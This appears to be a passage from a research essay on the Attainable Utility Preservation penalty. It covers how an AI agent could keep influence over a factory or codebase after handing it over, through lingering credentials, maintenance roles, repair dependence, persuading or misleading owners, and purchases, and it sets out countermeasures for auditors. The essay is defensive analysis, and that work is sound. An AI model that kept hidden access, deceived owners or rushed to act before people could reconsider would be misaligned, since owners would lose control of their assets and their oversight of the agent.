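Whether the agent should lose reward for spillover is debatable. On AXRP, Filan suggested two ways to separate effects that an agent should offset from effects it should leave alone. One was to treat people's actions differently from events such as the wind, so that the agent would not count a person's use of what it had made as an effect to undo. The other was to distinguish actions that are only a means from the task's intended result. If an AI cures cancer, for example, the later effects of the cure are desirable by default. Turner thought both might work for practical purposes but would probably get messy and leave edge cases that an agent could exploit.

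Handovers are an edge case for the first suggestion. If the penalty excluded everything the owner did, it would also exclude whatever the agent had talked the owner into doing. Ignoring spillover would also leave a polluted river unpenalized, the sort of side effect AUP was designed to prevent. It seems better to keep spillover in the score but calculate it separately from the gains that come through channels.

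### Attainable utility and control

Spillover is possible because an agent can attain utility from things it doesn't control. Every agent, even one that can't move, can fully attain an auxiliary goal that rewards the sun for rising. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, and an agent doesn't control bicycle production that would go ahead whatever it did. Requiring reliability also excludes some channels that AUP counts. A free channel with a one-in-twenty chance of working hardly amounts to control of a factory, but it still raises attainable utility by a twentieth of the gain from success.

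The measure of power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has the same feature, because it averages attainable rewards. An agent stuck forever in one state still has a power of 1/2 if rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and its power rises with the number of states it can choose from.

Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of human power in which someone who can choose for certain between k different goals has a power of log₂ k. Someone with a single unavoidable outcome therefore has a power of zero.

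| Outcomes to choose between | Average attainable reward | Logarithmic measure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 |

Heitzig and Potham also require power to add up across parts of the world that don't interact. If their measure is applied to the agent, a factory with a fixed future that the agent can't influence adds log₂ 1, or zero, however useful its products are. The measure also differs from AUP in how it treats reliability. AUP treats a gain of 0.30 on one goal the same as gains of 0.15 on each of two goals. Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, the single larger gain counts for more when both goals start at the same level, because the measure gives more weight to being able to achieve something dependably.

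A third approach compares sets of options instead of adding up scores. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls an agent more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). The paper notes that its ways of comparing these sets leave many pairs of situations unranked. The owner's factory is probably one of these cases if "larger" means containing everything in the other set. Every outcome the agent can bring about after building includes a factory, and none does after the no-op, so neither set contains the other.

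The paper also considers a score that averages, over all possible events, the highest probability the agent can give each one. This always produces a number, but it brings back the problem with the sunrise. An agent with no choice at all scores exactly 1/2, because every event with probability q has an opposite event with probability 1 − q.

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, comes closer to what people mean by control. It is based on how much information an agent's actions can carry about its later observations, so a factory that runs the same way whatever the agent does adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Turner and colleagues rejected it as a basis for penalties because it depends too heavily on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

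A designer can separate control from spillover while still using attainable utility. For each goal, the designer can subtract what the agent would get by doing nothing from now on from what it could attain. The remainder is what the agent's own actions can add. Suppose the agent could attain 0.40 on the cycling goal and would get 0.10 by doing nothing, which leaves 0.30. The company's bicycles raise these figures to 0.45 and 0.15, so the remainder is still 0.30. A channel worth 0.08 would raise only the attainable figure, and the remainder would grow to 0.38.

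The subtraction fails if the agent has arranged things in advance. If the agent designs a factory that can only make bicycles, it has influenced production for years, but the bicycles would look like spillover because they appear even if the agent does nothing further.

### A factory the agent could build tomorrow

So far the agent has had only one chance to build. If the site stays available, most of the penalty disappears, as it did for machine parts in the three-goal example, even when the agent keeps the factory. After the no-op, the agent can still attain 0.6988 on each of the five goals at γ = 0.996. Building today adds 0.0012 per goal, which is 0.4% of 0.30, and the agent loses less than 0.001 from its task reward.

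More generally, if the next chance comes after k steps, building now adds 0.30 × (1 − γᵏ) per goal.

| Next chance to build | Gain per goal from building now | PENALTY / SCALE | Loss of task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| After 30 steps | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After 365 steps | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If an agent can be sure of getting from one state to another in k steps, then starting in the second state instead of the first can raise its attainable utility by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward between 0 and 1. This is because the agent could travel to the second state anyway, and at worst it would earn nothing for those k steps. For one step at γ = 0.996, the limit is 1 out of a possible 250, or 0.4%. The limit doesn't require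 the agent to be able to get back, so it applies even to a factory that nobody could ever demolish. A similar limit applies to losses, but that one does depend on how quickly the agent can get back.

This leniency is useful in many settings. In SafeLife, the AUP agent could push crates around with little penalty because it could put them back later. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state was more constrained and consistently earned less reward. But the leniency also lets an agent that could build a factory at any time build one and keep it with almost no penalty.

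A stronger objection is that an agent never really gains power by building, because it "always had" the power and people have only now noticed. There is a good argument for this. The agent's attainable utility for a goal in its current state already equals the value of its best available action, so no action can leave it with more, except by luck.

This is true even in the original example, where the agent has only one chance to build. Before deciding, the agent could already attain 0.70 on each of the five goals. Building keeps each at 0.70, while the no-op lets each fall to 0.40. The total penalty of 1.5 is the difference between using the chance to build and wasting it. AUP can register a gain only because it compares the action with doing nothing instead of with the agent's current prospects, so it registers almost no gain when doing nothing would barely reduce those prospects.

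The objection is correct about the mathematics, but it overlooks that someone with money in the bank seems more powerful to people than someone who could raise the same amount tomorrow, partly because somebody might stop the second person before then. AUP can account for this risk if the model of the environment includes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will withdraw the site before the next step. Building today then adds 0.031 per goal, about 26 times as much as when the site is certain to remain. With such a model, an agent that rushes to build before people can reconsider receives a larger penalty.

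Another possible remedy is to calculate attainable utility for a weaker planner that wouldn't think of building the factory. Building it would then count as a large gain. But the penalty would no longer reflect what the agent knows how to do, and a designer would have to decide how weak to make the planner.

A standing option to build also changes the result for a factory that belongs to someone else. Suppose there is only one site, it will stay available until somebody uses it, and the agent builds there for the company with every channel closed and no spillover. The agent has given up its own chance to build, so the five goals fall from 0.6988 to 0.40. The absolute-change penalty counts this loss and subtracts about 0.18 from the agent's task reward, although the agent has gained nothing. The same penalty also counts a loss when handing over is a separate step. An increase-only penalty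 would be zero. If there were plenty of other sites just as good, the agent would lose nothing by using one for the company, and both penalties would be zero.

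## Access that remains after a factory or codebase is handed over

The 50% channel in the ten-goal example could have been almost anything, but the most likely channels come from the construction work. An agent that has built and tested a factory tends to finish with logins, a maintenance job or knowledge that nobody at the company has, and signing over the deed doesn't remove any of these.

### The right to a factory and the ability to use it

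Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso found the same gap between title and use in their work on who profits from forests and land. *A Theory of Access* (Ribot and Peluso 2003) defines access as "the ability to derive benefits from things" and property as the right to benefit from them. Someone can have either without the other. A thief has access without a right, while a family with a legal right to harvest a forest may get nothing from it because, as Ribot and Peluso point out in a later postscript, harvesting takes labor and selling takes a market.

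Attainable utility is an ability, as is access in Ribot and Peluso's sense, so AUP penalizes something close to losing or gaining access. They list technology, knowledge, labor, authority and capital among the things that give people access. Authority and capital matter most when an agent persuades the owner or pays for what it wants. Technology, knowledge and labor cover most of what an agent retains from having built the asset.

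The theory also distinguishes controlling access from maintaining it. Whoever controls access decides whether others may use a thing. Maintaining access means spending effort or resources to keep one's own use open. *Access revisited*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the theory, gives the example of owners who control the means of production and workers who keep their access through labor, passing part of the benefits to the owners. After a real handover, an agent should be at most in the workers' position, able to use the factory only as long as the company allows it.

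*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, examines what a company gets when it becomes the owner of another firm. The paper starts from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every situation. A contract can give someone specific rights over an asset, but the owner has the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer, and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

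In a handover, the company should decide everything that its agreement with the agent doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, which is a reasonable simplification for firms that can take each other to court. The simplification fails when a company holds the deed but the agent has the only working password.

Ribot and Peluso doubt that anyone can model access in a general way, since every case has its own history and social relations. That caution applies to the channel formula, p · γᵏ · g − cost, which gives a channel's value for a given p. Someone still has to visit the factory to find out who can log in, who can repair what, and how quickly the managers notice a change.

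### Credentials

A credential is anything a machine accepts as proof that a user may operate it, such as a password or a digital key. Suppose the company controls the factory in every other way from the first step, but there is a 90% chance that the agent's credential still works. A working credential gives the agent full use of the factory, immediately and for free.

Gain per goal = 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27

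PENALTY = 5 × 0.27 = 1.35

PENALTY / SCALE = 1.35 / 4.0 = 0.3375

This is nine tenths of the 0.375 for a factory the agent keeps outright. The agent loses 0.23 from its task reward instead of 0.25, so the company's ownership makes very little difference under AUP.

To end this access, the company has to make the machines reject the credential, which otherwise still works after the project is declared finished. The company also needs a list of every credential the machines accept, because the agent may have set up accounts during construction that the company never issued.

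The calculation treats the login as permanent if it works at all. But if the company is going to cancel it after k steps, the agent can get only 1 − γᵏ of the gain. With the same 90% chance that the login works and γ at 0.996, the ratios are:

| When the company cancels the login | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0.009 |
| After 30 steps | 0.04 |
| After 100 steps | 0.11 |
| After 365 steps | 0.26 |
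| Never | 0.3375 |

If a step is a day, cancelling the login within a week removes about 97% of the penalty. An auditor should take the delay from the company's records of when it cancelled old logins, since a written policy may specify a much shorter delay. The table also assumes that the agent can't use the login to secure some other kind of access before it lapses, and if the agent can, the cancellation date hardly matters.

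### Maintenance and update roles

An agent with a maintenance role occasionally changes how the factory runs, but doesn't run it. Suppose it installs an update every 30 steps, starting immediately, and each update could turn the whole factory to some auxiliary goal until the company reversed it. The company takes three steps to notice and reverse each update, then lets the agent install the next one as usual. The agent can then get about a tenth of the full gain, for a ratio of 0.04.

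That company is implausibly forgiving. If it dismissed the agent after the first such update, the agent could get only three steps of use, and the ratio would fall below 0.005. So the result depends much more on whether the owner in the model has a memory than on how often the factory needs updating.

The company can end this access by making its own staff or another supplier responsible for the updates. Cancelling the agent's everyday login isn't enough if the machines still install whatever the agent sends. A cheaper measure is to have an independent reviewer check each update before it takes effect. This leaves the channel open but lowers p by an amount that depends on how well the reviewer understands the machines.

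### Standing permission to operate

Grossman and Hart note that a firm can give another firm specific authority over its machines while still owning them. Suppose the company hires the agent to run the factory, with a mandate to make bicycles. The company must approve any other use, and it blocks four of every five such requests. If the requests are equally valuable, the agent can get a fifth of the full gain.

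Gain per goal = 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06

PENALTY / SCALE = (5 × 0.06) / 4.0 = 0.075

The agent loses 0.05 from its task reward, compared with 0.23 when it had the login. (This leaves out spillover from the bicycles.)

Keeping the job also takes work. If doing it well enough to keep it lowers what the agent can attain on each goal by 0.02, the gain falls to 0.04 and the ratio to 0.05. But any mandate leaves some decisions open, such as which supplier to use or what to do with spare machine time at night. The company has the right to make these decisions, but the operator will make them whenever nobody from the company is paying attention. If that discretion is worth a tenth of full use, it could add almost 0.04 to the ratio.

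The model's treatment of approvals could be a more serious error. The figure of 0.075 assumes that each approval covers one use. If a single approval could give the agent permanent use of the whole factory, an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would keep asking until it got one. With one request per step and a one-in-five chance each time, it would succeed after four refusals on average, and the ratio would be about 0.37, higher than for the login. Even with one request every 30 steps, the ratio would be 0.26. A company that refuses most requests is therefore well protected only if its approvals expire.

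To end the operator role, the company has to withdraw the agent's permission and find someone else to run the factory. Withdrawing the permission takes a signature, but training a replacement may take months, and a company without a replacement will probably leave the permission in place. These forms of access also overlap, so if the agent has both the login and the operator's job, cancelling the login still leaves a ratio of 0.075.

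### Dependence on the agent for repairs

An agent with no login or job may still be the only one who can fix the machines. In that case the company, like the family with the forest, has full rights to its property but can't benefit from it without help.

Grossman and Hart explain why this gives the agent some influence. A printer who owns the press gets a better price for the second print run because the printer can refuse if negotiations fail, and a sole repairer can refuse too. Suppose the first serious breakdown comes after 100 steps, and the company would then permanently give the agent a tenth of the factory's capacity to get it running again. The gain is 0.67 × 0.03, or 0.02 per goal, and the ratio is 0.025.

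If another engineer could do the repair in five steps, the company would have little reason to give up more than about five steps' worth of production, which equals a tenth of the capacity for 50 steps. The ratio then falls below 0.005, even though the agent's skill hasn't changed.

Changing passwords does not remove access that the agent keeps because the company needs it for repairs. Before a machine breaks down, the company needs manuals, spare parts and at least one person who has already repaired the machines without the agent. A transfer cannot remove what the agent learned by building the factory, but the company can stop depending on that knowledge. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company could keep operating if it dismissed the agent tomorrow, as well as whether it is allowed to dismiss it.

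### Why a codebase is different

A factory is a rival asset, meaning that one party's use of it interferes with another's. While the company is using the machines to make bicycles, the agent can't use them to make beds. Code can be copied, so both can run it at once. Even after the company receives the code, the copyright and every password, the agent can keep using its own copy. Changes the company makes on its own servers don't affect that copy. Only someone who controls the agent's storage can delete it, and the company can't easily check that no other copies exist.

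But a company that takes over a codebase usually gets more than source code, the text that programmers write:

- The running service consists of servers and the accounts that control them. It is rival in much the same way as a factory, and the company ends the agent's access by the same means.
- The data can be copied, but much of it goes out of date. To end the agent's access, the company has to stop new data from reaching the agent as well as get the old copies deleted.
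- Users can't be copied, but the agent may keep a way to reach them. The company needs sole control of the contact list and of the address where users find the service.

Grossman and Hart make a similar point about insurance sellers, who may be employees or independent and may earn commission either way. They argue that independent sellers differ mainly in owning their client lists. If the firm owned the list and the seller's other important assets, they would consider the seller as much a part of the firm as an employee. By the same reasoning, who has the list matters much more than whether a contract calls the agent a contractor, a tool or a former developer.

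Suppose the factory in the ten-goal example were an online service. Full use of the service raises five goals from 0.40 to 0.70. The code alone raises them only to 0.43, because it comes with no customers or records. The code and data together raise them to 0.50. The agent has one chance to gather the data and win the users. The result then depends on whether it could still write the code after a no-op.

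| What the agent can still use | PENALTY / SCALE if it could never write the code later | PENALTY / SCALE if it could write the code in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.0375 | 0.0001 |
| Code and data | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Code, data, servers and users | 0.375 | 0.33 |

Keeping a copy of code that the agent could write at any time adds almost nothing to its penalty, as with the factory that it could build tomorrow. Deleting that copy, so that only the company has the code, changes the penalty just as little. The ratios for data, servers and users fall much less, because the agent can't produce those by itself in one step.

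Releasing the code as open source lets anyone use it, including the agent. The penalty can be higher than for a sale to one company, even though nobody gets an exclusive advantage. The ratio is zero if the agent sells the code, deletes its copy and can't rewrite it, but 0.0375 if it releases the code, which nobody can then take back. The ratio for a release might be somewhat lower for goals that involve competition, because rivals would also have the code.

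Copyright may not prevent reuse either. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening*, a commentary from November 2026, describes a project whose code someone rewrote with AI and released under a different license. It argues that people can now do this with any open-source code. Courts may disagree, but an adverse ruling would lower the agent's score only if someone could detect the copying and stop it. That is plausible for a public product that competes with the company's, but much less so for code the agent runs privately.

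### How cheaply AI can rebuild software

How close a real agent is to the right-hand column of the table depends on the resources it needs to write the code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the AI evaluation group METR, offers the most careful measurements. It asks AI models to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original, read its documentation and try sample tests, but have no internet access. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests so that a model can't pass by memorizing the answers.

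Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks.

If a step in the example is a day, keeping a copy of code that the agent could rewrite in one day gives a ratio of 0.0001. The ratio would be 0.002 if rewriting took two weeks, and 0.014 if it took 17 weeks. A kept copy was therefore worth measuring when rewriting took months, but it matters very little for an agent that can rewrite the code overnight.

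Epoch AI's programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the original code in training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped. But models also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization, and failed on some that did. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Stronger models have come out since.

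Reports about commercial products are less careful but closer to what a company might receive from an agent. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, October 2026) described mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office. The title refers to decomp.dev, a hobbyist site that tracked volunteers' efforts to recreate the source code of video games. Each game used to take years, and the site closed after AI made much of that work trivial.

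One developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to build replacements for seven Adobe applications and predicted that they would match the originals within about a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer later called the project nowhere near ready. According to the project's roadmap, it was 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours left. One agent working nonstop would need roughly 96 to 171 days to finish, and ten agents would need 10 to 17 days if the work divided evenly.

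The game projects also had advantages that most software lacks. Many built on five or six years of volunteer work, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out, and AI mostly finished what was left. The agents could also check their output against the original game, byte for byte, any number of times, which TechSpot considers the main reason for their success.

In the no-op branch of AUP's calculation, nobody has written the program, so the agent would have to design it with nothing to check it against. The rebuilding reports therefore understate the work involved, and the true ratio for a kept copy is probably higher than the MirrorCode times suggest.

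After a handover, the finished program exists, so an agent that has deleted its copy but can still run the program can rebuild it. If rebuilding takes k steps, the agent keeps γᵏ of the code's value, which is 99.6% for a one-day job and 62% for one that takes 17 weeks. So deleting the copy removes little of a capable agent's gain unless the company also blocks the agent's access to the program. Running the program only on the company's servers would help, because the agent would see no more of it than an ordinary user does.

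*When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) argues that a product's data, distribution, trust and the routines customers have built around it remain defensible. Support, security and compliance also still cost money. Project figures quoted there put an AI-written rebuild of Photoshop at about 76% of the original's range of features by late November, but only 46% of professional readiness. For a small command-line tool with exact tests, an auditor could reasonably treat the code as worth almost nothing and look only at who controls the servers, the data and the contact with users. For an application the size of Photoshop, a finished, working copy still saves an agent months of effort, so the auditor should count it too.

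## Persuading the owner

An agent with no login, no job and no role in repairs can still send the company a message. If someone there reads it and might act on it, the agent has a way to influence the factory.

Like any channel, persuasion counts even if the agent never uses it, because the best plan for an auxiliary goal may be to get the company's help. The agent might ask politely, argue its case for months, mislead the managers about what a part is for, or offer whatever money it can afford. An agent that has never asked the company for anything gets the same penalty as one that lobbies it every day, if both would do equally well by trying.

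Honesty doesn't help the agent's score either, because attainable utility includes what the agent could get by lying, even if it never lies while doing its task. A designer who is sure that the agent can't lie could leave false statements out of the actions in the model. Honesty so far is weaker evidence, because it shows what the agent chose to do, not what it could have done.

### The chance of success depends on the goal

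In the ten-goal example, full use of the factory adds 0.30 to each of five goals. Suppose the agent would ask the company for full, permanent use and get an answer at once. The chance that the company agrees depends on what the agent wants to make.

| Auxiliary goal | Chance that the owner agrees | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair parts | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| School desks | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Casings for the agent's own servers | 0.1 | 0.03 |
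| Weapon parts | 0 | 0 |
| Locks to keep the company out of its own factory | 0 | 0 |

PENALTY is 0.30 and SCALE is 4.0, so their ratio is 0.075, and the agent loses 0.05 from its task reward. Wheelchair parts and school desks account for nine tenths of that loss, and most owners would consider both harmless.

The ratio happens to be the same as for an agent hired to run the factory whose owner approves one request in five, whatever the request is. But the agent that has to persuade the owner can never get weapon parts, and a designer who cares about that difference has to look at each goal separately. The zeros are the hardest figures to estimate. If the agent could pass off weapon parts as bicycle parts one time in ten, the ratio would rise only from 0.075 to 0.0825, though this would probably worry the owner more than anything else in the table.

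A company that likes the idea of wheelchair parts is more likely to offer some spare machine time than full, permanent use of its factory. If each agreement covered a tenth of the factory's capacity, and the gains were proportional, the ratio would be 0.0075.

### Whether advice is power

It seems odd to penalize an agent because a company might take its advice. Political theorists disagree about whether persuasion is a form of power. Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, note that Felix Oppenheim counts it as power and William Connolly does not. Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power: A Radical View*, answers both yes and no, and sees no way to resolve the conflict. He answers yes because the persuader gets someone to do or think what they otherwise wouldn't. He answers no because the other person freely accepts the reasons, so the reasons, rather than the persuader,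 seem responsible for the change.

Suppose the agent tells the company that a nearby hospital is short of wheelchairs. The company phones the hospital, finds that this is true and starts making parts. The company has used its control of the factory and still has it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation gets around that scrutiny. Lukes also reserves the word "power" for cases where interests conflict, and by that definition most of the 0.075 is influence rather than power. Counting it has the perverse effect of penalizing an agent whose advice is worth taking more than one whose advice is useless.

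Even someone who counts advice as power needn't object to the advice. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so it would be wrong to say the coach disempowers them.

The case for counting advice as power is that an owner who can't judge it gains little from being free to reject it. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior tries to find out whether it is the best one. If the superior succeeds, they pick the project they prefer. Otherwise, they approve the proposal for fear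 of choosing something worse.

If the agent always has a proposal, it has real authority over the decisions that the company doesn't learn enough to judge. That share is 20% if the company can judge four in five proposals, and 80% if its managers are overloaded and can judge only one in five, even though the company could overrule the agent every time. The model assumes that the subordinate's proposals do the superior some good on average, so a company that distrusted the agent would behave differently.

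Lukes makes the related point that a person's interests are for that person to judge, independently of whoever has power over them. A company that learned everything it knows about the factory from the agent can't easily make that judgment independently, even when the request is for school desks.

AUP in effect counts what the agent could get by persuading the owner, because its formula measures what the agent could achieve by any means. This seems right for an owner who depends on the agent for facts, but too harsh for one who can check them. A designer could calculate the score twice, first with every plan allowed and then only with plans in which the agent tells the truth and the company has time to check. If the company would agree to make server casings only after the agent misled it, the ratio falls from 0.075 in the first calculation to 0.0675 in the second, and the difference of 0.0075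 is what the agent could get by deception. The second calculation also needs a rule about omissions, because the agent can mislead the company with true statements by leaving out other facts.

### Owners the agent could already persuade

The penalty counts only what building the factory adds. Suppose the company already owns an identical factory with plenty of spare capacity, and its managers would answer a request for either one the same way. After the no-op, the agent can attain 0.58 for wheelchair parts, 0.49 for desks and 0.43 for casings. Building a second factory doesn't change these figures, so the ratio is zero.

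If a different company owns the existing factory and decides independently, the new factory gives the agent a second owner to persuade. Its chance of getting wheelchair parts from at least one owner rises from 0.6 to 0.84. The chances for desks and casings rise to 0.51 and 0.19. PENALTY is 0.162 and SCALE is 4.3, so their ratio is about 0.04.

An agent that could talk almost any factory owner into almost anything could therefore get a very small penalty, because it would have had most of the gain before it built anything. The AUP penalty would reflect the agent's persuasiveness only at a step that increased it, such as first getting access to the managers.

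### How well AI persuades people

The chances in the table are invented. Recent experiments have measured how well AI persuades individuals, but not how well it persuades companies deciding how to use a factory.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

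| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

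In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI's effect on attitudes had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation 4.5 months after the donation experiment.

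Open persuasion works far better than covert persuasion, according to Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and, after 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, randomly assigned them to groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income for the next eight weeks, whenever the topic fitted. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

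Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never received the message. But even among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

The weak covert result does little to lower an agent's AUP score, because an agent pursuing the goal would argue openly if open argument works ten times better. The covert figure is more relevant to a company that refuses to discuss the factory with the agent but still uses the agent for other work. Even then, covert persuasion could have a larger effect than the one measured, because the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained.

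The finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to an owner's decision. Participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then talked to an AI that favored one fund, or read cards that did the same, and divided the money again. Finally, they could stake a small real bonus on their choice. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to switch to the fund it favored and to stake money.

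An AI told to use manipulative tactics did not do significantly better on either measure than one told not to deceive, although the second AI also had a hidden goal. In a similar experiment on food supplements, the manipulative AI changed more people's minds. So an agent's best plan may involve deception for some requests but not others.

None of this gives an auditor a value for p. The 21 points from the basic income experiment are weak evidence for one, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and supporting it in a survey has no consequences for the participant. As Burnell and Reeve point out, a person can accept someone's reasons without acting on them. A company with a costly factory has more to lose than a participant with a £1 bonus, and it can ask its engineers or wait a week. If an auditor short of data still took the 21 points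 as a 21% chance for each of the five goals, the ratio would be about 0.08.

An agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would also have advantages that the AI in these experiments lacked. It could prepare for months, choose when to ask, and try again with a different manager. It might know the factory better than anyone at the company. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well an agent would persuade a real owner. The fading matters less if the company signs a ten-year contract on the day it is persuaded than if it reviews production every month and the agent has to keep persuading it.

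### What an owner can do to lower the chance

Adding decision-makers helps only if they can block each other. These figures apply if each manager has the same chances of agreeing as in the first table and decides independently.

| Who must agree | Wheelchair parts | School desks | Server casings | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Either of two managers | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
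| Both of two managers | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| All three managers | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

Requiring two approvals cuts the ratio by more than half. It also takes the company more time and blocks good ideas, since the chance of approving wheelchair parts falls from 60% to 36%. Real managers don't decide independently, particularly if they all read the same memo from the agent. Aghion and Tirole add that co-owners who share the profits may each leave the checking to the others, and that a subordinate can sometimes play several superiors off against each other.

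Fixed rules of use take the decision away from the managers. If the company's charter allows the factory to make only bicycles, the agent has to get the charter changed before it can get anything else. A 90-day notice period for changes isn't much protection by itself, because with one step per day and γ at 0.996, the agent would still keep about 70% of the value of a successful request. The rule works mainly by making success less likely, for example by requiring a shareholder vote. But it also means the company misses or delays profitable uses that nobody thought of when writing the charter.

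Independent advice raises the share of proposals that the company can judge for itself. The company pays for it in fees and staff time, even when the agent's proposal turns out to be fine. Getting advice also delays the decision, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a superior is more likely to approve an urgent proposal unchecked. The adviser has to check the facts, because people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An adviser who consults another copy of the same AI system isn't independent.

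The company could also limit how much the agent writes and how fast. This costs almost nothing to set up, but managers would learn less from each exchange. The limits also wouldn't bring the chance of persuasion near zero, since the AI held to human length and speed was still about as persuasive as a coached debater.

Cutting off contact altogether brings the ratio for direct persuasion to zero, but the company loses everything the agent could have told it. Suppose the best use of the factory is worth 100 to the company, and the company finds it without help half the time. Otherwise it would accept the agent's proposal, worth 60 on average. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, the company can expect 80 with the agent's advice and 50 without it, before the cost of its own research. (The real loss may be smaller, because a company without an adviser would probably do more research.)

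The ban also has to cover indirect contact. An agent could write to the company's customers or give a story to a trade magazine, and recommendations in a manual it wrote during construction may keep reaching the owner for years. A company that still needs the agent for repairs can't cut off contact with it until someone else has learned to do them.

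## Buying the asset or what it produces

A company that never answers the agent's messages may still sell bicycles to anyone who pays, because it wants customers. If the agent has money, it can benefit from the factory without having a login or persuading anyone.

### The factory, its machine time and its products

An agent that buys the factory gets the right to decide everything its contracts leave open, and it can resell the factory later. An agent that rents machine time chooses what the machines make during the lease, within the limits the lease sets. If the agent only buys products, the company still decides what to make.

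Buying the factory or its products uses money that the agent could have spent on the same goal in another way, so only the gain over that alternative counts. Suppose buying the products adds 0.30 to the attainable utility of each of the five goals the factory helps, as much as running the factory would. Without the factory, the agent would have spent that money on something else that added 0.24. The gain is therefore 0.06 per goal.

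PENALTY = 5 × (0.30 − 0.24) = 0.30

PENALTY / SCALE = 0.30 / 4.0 = 0.075

The agent loses 0.05 from its task reward. With invented prices for the factory and a 100-step lease, the three purchases compare like this:

| What the agent buys | Benefit per goal | What the money would otherwise add | Surplus | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole factory | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| All its machine time for 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
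| Its products | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.075 |

The first row is zero because the agent wouldn't buy at that price. A company usually won't sell a factory for less than it expects to earn from it, so a buyer gains only if it has a better use for the factory. If the agent can afford just one of these purchases, its gain is the largest of the three, not their sum.

The channel formula subtracts the cost whether or not the attempt succeeds, but a buyer normally pays only if the sale goes through, so the formula needs a small change here. If the company accepts half of the agent's orders, the expected surplus is half of 0.06, or 0.03. The original formula would give 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.24, which is negative and so counts as zero.

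The agent also has only one budget, yet the penalty counts the surplus five times, because attainable utility treats each goal separately.

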